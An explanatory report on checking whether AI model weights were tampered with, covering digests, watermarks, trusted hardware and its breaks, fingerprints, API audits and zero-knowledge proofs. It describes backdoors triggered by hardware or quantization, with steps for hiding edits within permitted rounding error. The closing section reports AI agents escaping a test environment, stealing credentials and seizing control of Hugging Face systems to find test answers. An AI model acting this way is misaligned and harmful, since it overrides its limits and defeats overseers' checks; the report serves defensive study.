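A more direct way to detect changed weights is to recompute their digests while the model runs. A model like Gemma reads nearly all its weights to generate one token for one user, so an extra pass over them after every hundredth token would add only about 1% to the data read, though hashing also takes time.

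Two designs from 2021 reduced the hashing time. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) divided each layer's weights into groups and stored a two-bit checksum for each group. The software recomputed the checksums while the model ran and set all the weights in a group to zero if its checksum had changed. On ResNet-18, a small image model, the method detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 malicious bit flips and restored accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. It added less than 1% to the running time in a simulation.

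In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) saved time by hashing only the layers in which bit flips do the most damage.

Both designs are meant to detect attacks that severely reduce a model's accuracy. They are weaker against subtle tampering, because many different changes leave a two-bit checksum the same, and an attacker can alter a layer that HASHTAG does not hash. A cryptographic digest of every tensor avoids both weaknesses but takes longer to compute.

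Whichever method an operator uses, they cannot always take the expected values directly from the attestation record. Loading software may convert the weights to another number type, join several matrices into one or split them between GPUs, so the bytes in memory differ from those in the file. The operator then has to load a trusted copy with the same settings and compute the expected values from that.

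### Weights edited by a software library

An attacker doesn't need Rowhammer if their code is already running alongside the model. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) of the security company Stealthium demonstrated this in October with a malicious Python library.

When the model's software imported the library, the library inserted itself into PyTorch, the widely used toolkit that ran the model. Once the software switched the model from training to answering questions, the library made a small change to one weight matrix in a middle layer, using ROME, a 2022 method for rewriting a particular fact in a model. The model then gave a fundamentally different answer to the same question, although its file on disk had not changed.

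Most security tools look for suspicious files, programs and network connections, and this attack produced none. The edit consisted of ordinary GPU operations, like those the model uses to answer a question. Stealthium's sensor links each GPU operation to the Python code that requested it, so it can show that an unexpected library was involved. The company describes its method for detecting the changed weights themselves as ongoing research. A demonstration on one small model can't show how many false alarms the sensor would raise on a busy server.

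A trusted execution environment would catch the library if someone added it to an already approved system image, because the start-up measurement would change and the check would fail. But if the operator unknowingly included the library when building the image, the approved measurement already covers it and the check passes. Hashing the weights in memory after the edit would reveal the change, as long as the library did not also interfere with the hashing program.

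### Random checks from a secure area

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that runs separately from the model's own software. It is meant for phones and similar devices, where a reseller might replace the language model that the manufacturer installed. The secure area of such a device is usually too small to hold the whole model, but it can check a few layers at a time.

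AttestLLM uses hidden patterns called *watermarks* instead of digests. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights in each layer. When the layer processes certain secret inputs, its output then encodes a secret string of bits, about 20 per layer on average. The changes had almost no effect on the quality of the models' answers. On the device, the check works as follows:

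1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the secure area requests a check.
2. The secure area chooses a few layers at random, and the device copies them in.
3. The secure area runs the secret inputs through each layer and decodes the bits.
4. If any bit is wrong, or the layers don't arrive in time, the device stops the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, checking four layers at a time. They retrained four randomly chosen layers on different data. All four lost part of their watermark, while the other 28 still passed.

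A single check has a 57% chance of choosing none of the four altered layers. Over ten checks, which take 1,000 tokens, the chance of missing them every time falls to about 0.36%. The paper's formula also gives the chances for other settings:

| Layers per check | Tokens between checks | Chance of missing four altered layers over 1,000 tokens | Chance of missing one altered layer |
|---|---|---|---|
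| 2 | 100 | 6.6% | 52% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.36% | 26% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.0005% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 200 | 6.0% | 51% |

An attacker who alters only one layer therefore has a good chance of going undetected during a short conversation, but that chance keeps falling with longer use.

More frequent or larger checks slow the device down. At the settings the researchers chose, generating each token took an average of 8.3% longer for models with 8-bit weights and 9.3% longer for those with 4-bit weights. Running an entire 8-bit model inside the secure area, piece by piece, took 626% longer.

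The percentages in the table hold only if an altered layer always fails its check. The retrained layers did always fail, but a layer with a smaller edit, such as the single changed fact in Stealthium's demonstration, might still give nearly the same output for the secret inputs and pass the watermark check. The secure area could catch such edits by also computing a digest of each layer it receives.

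AttestLLM also monitors for programs that write to the model's memory. This monitoring would probably miss a Rowhammer attack because Rowhammer flips bits without writing to the target. The design also assumes the operating system has not been compromised, so it does not protect against an intruder who controls the operating system.

Watermarking also complicates an attestation authority's work because it changes the weights, so the developer's original digests no longer match. If each device has its own watermark, the authority needs a separate record for every device.

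### Releasing weights only to approved machines

The *Weight Custody Manifest* (WCM), which OPAQUE published in September 2026, is designed to prevent unapproved software from running a model. It is for developers who let customers run a secret model on the customers' own machines. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service called the *key broker* releases the key only to a machine that meets agreed conditions.

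These conditions are in a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved versions of the software that may run them. The developer and the operator of the key broker both sign it. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a machine gets the key:

1. The machine asks the key broker for a random number that it can use only once.
2. The machine's processor signs a report that contains the random number, a measurement of the running software and a newly made public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies a report too.
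3. The broker checks the signatures and whether the evidence is recent, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates involved.
4. If everything matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this machine can read it.

The last step prevents an attacker from forwarding another machine's valid report and receiving the key in its place. The machine must also renew its permission regularly. If it does not, it must stop the model and erase the key.

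OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on protected AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the machine as one ordinary Python program, with made-up hardware reports and a placeholder instead of a real key.

Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes a run of this demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the placeholder key when the program reported an approved software measurement and withheld it when the measurement differed. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite passed. These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not whether real hardware would keep the weights secret or report its software correctly.

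Siddique also points out that approved software can still be unsafe. If it contains a function for exporting the weights, that function will still work after the broker releases the key. A developer therefore has to review the software before approving its measurement.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Modelwrap and WCM both depend on the processor's signed report. Duddu and He explain in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) that the processor signs it with a secret key that the hardware protects. The report is good evidence only if that key has stayed secret and nobody can interfere with the protected memory.

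Several teams have broken these assumptions with cheap equipment. In *BadRAM* (2024), De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues attacked AMD's version of the technology with about $10 worth of parts. They reprogrammed a small chip on a memory module to overstate the module's size. Two addresses then led to the same place in memory, which let the attackers bypass the processor's protection and forge start-up reports. AMD released an update that checks the memory's true size at start-up.

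A year later, De Meulemeester and colleagues got past this kind of check with *Battering RAM* (2025). They put a $50 device between the processor and its memory. The device behaved normally at start-up and redirected addresses only afterwards. The attack worked against both Intel and AMD processors.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and newer memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. The team used these repetitions to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their attestation reports. They could then run AI workloads without protection while the reports still looked genuine.

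Intel and AMD responded to the two 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not meant to protect against people with physical access to the machine. NVIDIA said that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk to its GPUs.

These replies are reasonable if the concern is a remote intruder, but less reassuring if it is a dishonest supplier, who owns the machines and can open them. A supplier with a stolen signing key could produce a valid report containing the correct root digest while running a tampered model. As Pogorelec notes about WCM, a valid signature looks the same whether the authorised hardware or a thief made it. A relying party therefore also needs assurance about where the machine is and who has physical access to it, for example from an independent data-centre operator.

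### The same weights on different chips

The same model can behave differently on two machines even when nobody alters the weights after a check. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a demonstration from November. CertiK's researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which they had connected to a specially trained version of the Qwen language model. The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only returned the greeting when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digests.

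The difference came from extremely small numbers. CertiK had both machines double 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰, about half of them negative. The A100 returned 2⁻¹²⁹ with the correct sign every time, while the Mac always returned zero.

Such a small number normally has no effect on a model's answer, but later weights can enlarge it, whereas zero stays zero however large the weights are. CertiK first trained the model to request the Calculator app, then trained another part of it to suppress the request. That second part works only if the tiny numbers survive, so it suppresses the request on the A100 but not on the Mac. The model contains no instruction to check which machine it is on.

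Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports another CertiK experiment, in which the researchers altered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original refused all 20 test requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered model still refused them all on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal. On 18 further requests, it showed signs of refusing 17 times on the Mac and never on the A100. The test only detected typical refusal phrases, so it doesn't show how often the model did what it was asked.

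Other researchers have produced similar backdoors without relying on such tiny numbers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result, and different chips use different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

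Möller and colleagues used these differences to make image-recognition models classify a chosen picture correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another. They adjusted the model until its scores for two classes were nearly equal on that picture, then rearranged weights or flipped a few bits until the two GPUs produced different classifications. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs except one, which gave identical results for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The method became less reliable when the researchers targeted several pictures at once.

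In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Sander and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to recognise the type of machine it was running on from the machine's rounding errors, and to behave differently on one chosen type. They did not need to choose particular inputs. They tested the model on hardware from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Alibaba. They report that, in a programming test with identical prompts, it was about three times as likely to write exploitable code on the target machine as on the others.

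A digest check would still reveal such a backdoor if someone added it to an honest developer's model. The danger arises when the developer is dishonest, or when an authority tests a model on one type of chip and approves it for all types. Test results for one copy apply to an identical copy only if both run on equivalent hardware and software.

An attestation record should state which chip, driver and serving software the testers used. CertiK recommends testing a model on the hardware where it will run and repeating the tests after any change to the hardware, drivers or serving software. A signed start-up report can help confirm that the software has not changed.

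*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary models also give different outputs on different GPUs, even with the same prompt and software and no randomness in the choice of tokens. An auditor who repeats a calculation on another chip may therefore see a mismatch even when the model has no backdoor.

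*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes how an auditor can reproduce a model's calculation bit for bit if the operator records enough information about how the model ran. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because software can imitate the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs. Any remaining difference would then need an explanation other than GPU arithmetic, such as altered weights or an unreported change to the software.

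## Checking models that were converted, fine-tuned or kept secret

Quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its digests, just as tampering does. If a supplier keeps the weights secret, the customer can't compute a digest at all. In both cases, whoever checks the model needs other evidence.

### Rounding four weights

Suppose a tensor holds four weights, and a volunteer converts them to 8-bit whole numbers between −127 and 127. The largest weight is 1.27, so the conversion tool divides every weight by 0.01 and rounds the result. When the model runs, the software multiplies the whole numbers by 0.01.

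| Original weight | Stored 8-bit number | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5234 | 52 | 0.52 |
| −0.3071 | −31 | −0.31 |
| 0.0826 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1.2700 | 127 | 1.27 |

With the inputs 2, 1, −1 and 1, the original weights give an output of 1.9271 and the rounded ones give 1.92, about 0.4% less. Rounding also changes the bytes and the number type, so the digests of the tensor, the file and the whole model all change. An attacker who flipped the sign of the first original weight would change the same three digests, but the output would fall to −0.1665.

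An authority that has the original model can repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings, then compare digests. This works for simple rounding but not for fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes that training is expensive and doesn't give exactly the same weights twice, so nobody can confirm a model's history by retraining it. Confirming that history therefore requires a record made during training.

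### Records that link a model to its parent

A derived model can have its own attestation record that contains the digest of its parent's record. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of five signed records:

1. **Training data:** a root digest that covers every document.
2. **Weights:** the digest of the full-precision model.
3. **Quantization, if any:** the digests of the original and the quantized model, the tool that converted it, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
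4. **Deployment:** the digest of the weights on a particular server and the public key of that server.
5. **Output:** the server's signature on each answer, together with digests of the prompt and the weights.

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a user can start from an answer and work back to the training data. The chain has no separate record for fine-tuning, although a developer could sign a fine-tuned model as a new set of weights.

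This draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one expired on 2 October 2026. It relies on P-256 signatures, which are not quantum-resistant, and leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision.

A dishonest volunteer could also sign a record that names a well-known parent for an unrelated model. Anyone with both models could detect this by recomputing the errors, but a user who checks only the signature would not.

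Secure hardware can make a false record harder to produce. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes PAL\*M, a system that quantizes or fine-tunes a model inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware then signs the digests of the original model, the settings and the result. PAL\*M includes the GPU in the protected area, so it can handle larger models than Atlas did in its tests. The researchers tested PAL\*M on three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The measurements added 4.7% to quantization time and at most 1.35% to fine-tuning time.

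The overhead was much higher for some work on the training data. Large datasets usually stay on disk, outside the protected area, and the training software reads them in random order. PAL\*M therefore uses a hash that gives the same result whatever order the data is read in. Depending on the task, this increased the processing time for such a dataset by 63% to 70%, but a developer needs to do it only once per dataset.

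A signed record of this kind shows how a model came from its parent. It is only as reliable as the hardware, and it doesn't show that the fine-tuning was harmless.

### Hiding a change within the permitted error

Sharif's draft suggests rejecting a quantized model if the errors in any layer are unusually large, but leaves the limits to whoever implements the scheme. Its sample record lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer. These can't both be correct, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144. The numbers only illustrate the format, but a checker should reject a real record with such a contradiction.

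Even correct error figures can't rule out an attack. The draft warns of models that behave well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes them, and cites a success rate of 88.7% without naming the study. An attacker could make such a model as follows:

1. The attacker trains a malicious model and quantizes it.
2. The attacker turns the 8-bit numbers back into full-precision weights.
3. The attacker trains these weights to behave well, but never lets one move so far that it would round to a different 8-bit number.
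4. The attacker publishes the full-precision model, which passes its tests.

Quantizing the published model restores the malicious version, even when an honest volunteer does it. The volunteer rounds every weight correctly, so every rounding error is within the normal limit.

In the example with four weights, the attacker can move each of the first three by up to 0.005 from its rounded value without changing the 8-bit file. The full-precision output can then be anywhere from 1.90 to 1.94, while the quantized output stays at 1.92. Real layers are much wider, so the attacker has more room. Suppose an output depends on 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the rounding step is still 0.01. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out and shift the output by about 0.18. If the attacker chooses the direction of every error so that they add up for one particular input, they shift the output by about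 10. The individual errors can have the same sizes as before, so the largest error and the mean squared error both look normal.

Error limits are more useful if the parent is trustworthy and only the conversion is in doubt. Even then, repeating the conversion is a stricter test, because with simple rounding each weight has only one correct 8-bit value. Some methods, such as GPTQ, use sample text to decide how to round, so the checker needs the same text. Safety testers should also test the quantized version that people will run, since it may behave differently from the parent.

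### Records of successive checkpoints

Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, record the training itself. The developer saves the weights at intervals and publishes a *commitment* to each checkpoint on a blockchain. A commitment is like a digest, but includes a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about the content. The developer then proves, without revealing any weights, that the checkpoints pass three checks:

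- **Start and end belong together.** The first checkpoint is much closer to the final weights than other random starting points are. The distance must be at least five standard deviations below their average.
- **The start was random.** The first weights follow the expected random distribution and are independent of each other.
- **The steps were small.** No two neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than a set limit.

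These checks are meant to stop a thief from inventing a training history for a stolen model. For example, if the thief produces fake checkpoints by mixing the final weights with random ones, the random starting point will usually be too far from the final weights to pass the first check.

The method is better suited to proving ownership than to detecting tampering. A developer who trains a backdoor into a model in small steps has a genuine training history, so the model passes. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model cannot start a new record from the downloaded weights, because those weights are not random, and would have to extend the original developer's record.

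The proofs also take far too long to make for a large language model. Checking one takes a fraction of a second, but making one for a commitment to 256 weights took 109 seconds on one processor thread, and the time grew in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, a proof for one checkpoint of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 400 years.

### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

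A *fingerprint* is an identifier that changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to each weight, so the derived model keeps the parent's large-scale pattern. Comparing fingerprints doesn't require a signed record, but the checker must be able to read both models' weights.

*modelDNA* (2026) uses a simple method of this kind. For each layer, the software computes the standard deviation of the weights in the attention matrices, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. This gives a list of numbers, one per layer. The software rescales the list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, does the same for the other model, and computes the correlation:

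*r* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / *n*

Here *a* and *b* are the two rescaled lists and *n* is the number of layers. Earlier work that *modelDNA* builds on found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models and above 0.9 between models derived from one another. A threshold of 0.8 would have separated the two groups without error.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) likewise reports that every weight-based method it compared separated related from unrelated models perfectly on a clean benchmark. Its own similarity score stayed at 0.996 or higher after quantization or using adapters, and at 0.855 or higher after fine-tuning or *pruning* (removing less important weights). The benchmark used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the test set had only three original models.

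*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based fingerprinting methods gave clearly lower similarity scores when comparing some extensively fine-tuned models with their originals. Its own method, which follows the model's computation instead of comparing weights directly, gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test.

A fingerprint also can't detect *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model has its own weights, and *Training Leaves Traces* reported a similarity score of only about 0.002.

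The tolerance that makes fingerprints useful also lets small malicious edits through. Fogel and colleagues planted a backdoor in six tensors without changing the attention matrices, so *r* would be exactly 1. Even reversing the order of the numbers in every attention matrix, which would wreck the model, would leave every standard deviation the same.

Comparing all the weights directly does not solve this. A common measure, *cosine similarity*, is 1 if two lists of weights point in exactly the same direction. For the four rounded weights above, it is 0.99999. If Fogel and colleagues had replaced all the weights in those six tensors with unrelated numbers of typical size, the similarity for the whole model would still be about 0.9998, because the tensors hold only 0.019% of the parameters.

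An attacker may also try to disguise a model's origin, and *modelDNA* notes that such attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. A fingerprint is therefore most useful to an authority for finding the likely parent of an unknown model. A result such as "probably derived from Gemma" is more informative than "unknown", but it should not count as a match.

### Comparing answers from a hidden model

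Many people use models through an *API*, a service that receives prompts and returns text. The customer never sees the weights, and the provider can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. If the advertised model is public, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's.

A single answer doesn't help identify a model, because models normally choose tokens at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off this randomness in tests with 100 prompts, but still never got exactly the same outputs from API services as from their own copies of the models. A checker therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

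Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token, then combines three averages:

difference = (similarity among reference answers) + (similarity among API answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups)

Suppose two reference answers agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree in only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, it should be close to zero. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the software can shuffle the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the difference is at least 6.

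With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantization and hidden watermarks in the generated text. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

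Cai and colleagues got weaker results. On smaller models, the same test usually detected quantization no more often than it raised false alarms. On a larger model, it lost nearly all its power when the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of the answers. They also trained classifiers to tell the original models' text from the quantized models' text, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

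Later tests try to detect a provider that replaces only some of the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the API for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Before the audit, they measure how often the advertised model and likely substitutes give untypical answers. The share of substituted answers then follows from the formula

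share = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

where *f* is the rate of untypical answers from the API, *a* the rate for the advertised model and *q* the rate for the substitute. If these are 13%, 1% and 40%, the provider has replaced about 31% of the answers. The same measurements show in advance how many requests the audit needs.

When a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, the method detected it in 85% of trials on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. This average excludes pairs of models that are too similar. The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their software or number types differed. This makes it too sensitive for a customer who only wants to know whether the provider has used a different model.

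Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this problem by allowing for the usual differences between honest providers. Their software runs each API answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model and computes

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gave it. An answer with a total surprise of 40, an expected surprise of 25 and a standard deviation of 4 has a *z* of (40 − 25) / 4 = 3.75. An answer with a *z* above 3 counts as untypical.

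Honest providers can shift all the scores, for example by changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. The software therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. It then flags the provider if the number of answers that are still atypical, out of 200, exceeds a limit. This limit is between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers chose these limits by running the trusted copy with many legitimate settings.

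The table shows how often the test detected a substitute that supplied 10% of 200 answers:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

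The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When Mei and colleagues applied the same allowances to the 2024 test, it detected none of the 10% substitutions.

These allowances again cause the test to miss some real changes. On short answers, it almost never flagged services that ran 4-bit versions of the models. But when a service added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flag doesn't show whether it was the weights or the instructions that changed.

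Cai and colleagues found that a model's token probabilities are much more useful for identifying it than its text alone, but many APIs return few or none. A provider can also recognise typical test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

Even a genuine sample of ordinary answers won't reveal a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger. Output tests are therefore a poor way to catch a saboteur, though they are reasonable for catching a provider who cuts costs.

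### Stored reference results

Another method is to give the model a fixed task and compare the result with one stored earlier. In a version described in the European Patent Office's record for application EP 4154196, *Methods and Apparatus for Attestation of an Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023), a server sends a device a "golden" dataset, and the device trains a model on it. The check passes or fails depending on how the results compare with the golden results.

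According to Prosecution Insights, a site that tracks patent applications, the claims in Intel's US counterpart application describe a device that stores the data and the expected results, loses its connection to the server, and then does the training and the comparison by itself. If the comparison fails, the device discards the model. As of May 2026, the US examiner had rejected the claims.

For a model that should not have changed at all, comparing digests takes much less computation than retraining. Retraining can also test whether the device's chip and training software work as expected, which matters if the device will continue training the model. But different chips round differently, so a device that has not been tampered with may not reproduce the stored weights exactly. In one claim, the device imitates the server's system state, which could reduce this problem. In another, the decision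 depends on the difference between the two sets of weights. A check that tolerates some difference has the same weakness as a fingerprint.

Other patent applications avoid the training. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* describes a design that stores a model's outputs for inputs chosen to activate as much of the model as possible. After deployment, a trusted execution environment runs the same inputs again and compares the new outputs with the stored ones layer by layer. USPTO.report's *Resiliency For Machine Learning Workloads* describes a system that puts the golden inputs in the same batch as a user's inputs, so it can check the weights during normal use.

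Comparing a model's outputs on golden inputs with the expected outputs could catch a serious memory error soon after it happens. But an attacker who knows the golden inputs can alter the model while preserving those outputs, so the operator should keep the inputs secret and change them regularly. These documents describe inventions and do not report detection rates.

### Proofs about secret weights

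A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a calculation used particular weights without revealing them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights.
2. A user sends a prompt.
3. The provider returns the answer and a proof.
4. The user's software checks the proof against the architecture, the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

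If the proof is valid, the provider knows weights that match the commitment and produce this answer from this prompt. A provider that switched to other weights would have to publish a new commitment or fail the check. An attestation authority could store the commitment in its record and link it to the version a laboratory tested.

*NanoZK* (2026) does something similar with an ordinary hash tree. The provider puts the weights into canonical form and publishes the tree's root digest. It then makes a separate proof for each layer, showing that the layer's weights belong to the tree and that its input is the previous layer's output. An altered layer would no longer match the published root.

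The main obstacle is the time it takes to make a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B and compared it with a faster protocol of its own:

| | zkLLM | Faster protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds, mostly to commit to the calculation |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
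| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |

The faster protocol reveals the values along one path through the model, including some of the weights, and the checker verifies only that path. This makes it less suitable for a developer who wants to keep every weight secret. Its security also depends on assumptions about how different models behave, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) describes a design for commercial APIs that keeps the weights hidden. The weights are fixed when the provider publishes the model, and each proof covers a sample of the large matrix multiplications. Many current models use only some of their parts, known as *experts*, for any one token, and the software doesn't have to read the experts that an answer didn't use.

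Similar proofs can cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces a certificate about the outcome of training and ties it to the released weights. Making the certificate took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The certificate is 17 to 20 MiB, small enough to store with an attestation record.

Trusted hardware still requires much less computation than a full proof like zkLLM's. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, hardware protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. But the customer has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine, while a zero-knowledge proof remains valid even if the provider controls all the hardware.

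A proof covers only the calculation it describes. If that calculation starts with tokens rather than the user's text, a provider could still alter the tokenizer or add instructions through the chat template. The authority would need to include those files in the proof or check them separately.

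## What has been observed in practice

Digital signatures are the only one of these methods whose use researchers have counted on a large scale, and the early counts were very low. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) covers 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, of which only 132 (0.21%) had signed *commits*, the sets of changes a maintainer saves to a repository.

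A signed commit is weaker evidence than a signed manifest. The commits before and after it may be unsigned, and a maintainer who signs a correction to the model card has probably not rechecked the weights.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, also measured how many of the existing signatures were sound. They compared Hugging Face with three registries, which are hubs for ordinary software:

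| Registry | Contents | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) | Provides its own signing tools | 100% |
| Maven Central | Java packages | Requires signatures | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discourages signatures | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | No policy | 20.2% |

A signature can fail verification without any tampering if the maintainer let the key expire, signed the wrong file, or never published the public key. If about 20% of the signed repositories in the 2023 count had valid signatures, users could have verified only about 27 of the 63,182 repositories counted.

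Nearly every package on Maven is signed because the registry requires it, while signing became rarer on PyPI after the registry stopped encouraging it. Neither news of major attacks nor new standards recommending signing had a measurable effect. Maintainers who had signed once usually continued. The registries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove why their signing rates differ, but it suggests that a hub's rules matter more than publicity about attacks.

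Both counts predate OpenSSF Model Signing, the 2025 format that covers a whole model, so they don't show how many developers use it.

### Signed models and verified signatures

NVIDIA adopted the new format early. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google has also worked on adding signatures to Kaggle, a model hub it owns.

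NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. Some of the models come from other developers. NVIDIA's example page is for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature proves that a copy matches the one NVIDIA published, but a user who wants to check that it also matches the one Meta released needs digests or a signature from Meta.

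A signature protects only users who verify it. The "Signed" badge in the catalogue shows that a signature exists, but to verify it, users have to install a separate program, download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. NVIDIA doesn't report how many users do this.

It is hard to measure how many users verify a model's signature because the check runs on their own computers. NVIDIA could make a rough estimate, since users download the signature separately from the model. If a model had 100,000 downloads and its signature had 2,000, probably no more than about 2% of users verified the model.

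NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the catalogue's server, so an intruder who controlled that server could replace the certificate along with the model and the signature. Only users who had kept the original certificate from an earlier download, or obtained it elsewhere, would get an error.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, intruders gained enough access to Hugging Face that they could probably have altered some public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

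OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report describes what the *agents*, the running copies of these models, did there:

- **10 July:** An agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed changes to the site and shared them with other agents.
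- **11 July:** Agents uploaded datasets designed to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's servers. They first read secret files and then ran their own commands.
- **12 July:** Agents gained administrator-level control of some of the company's systems.
- **13 July:** Agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request never led to a merge or a release.

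The agents ran code on 41 servers. They could probably have altered any models belonging to the 14 users just by logging in.

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the site). It also said it had verified that its container images and software packages were clean. It didn't explain in the disclosure how it checked the models or the software.

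On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the published images and packages matched their expected digests. The summary also lists the public models as unaffected but does not mention comparing their digests.

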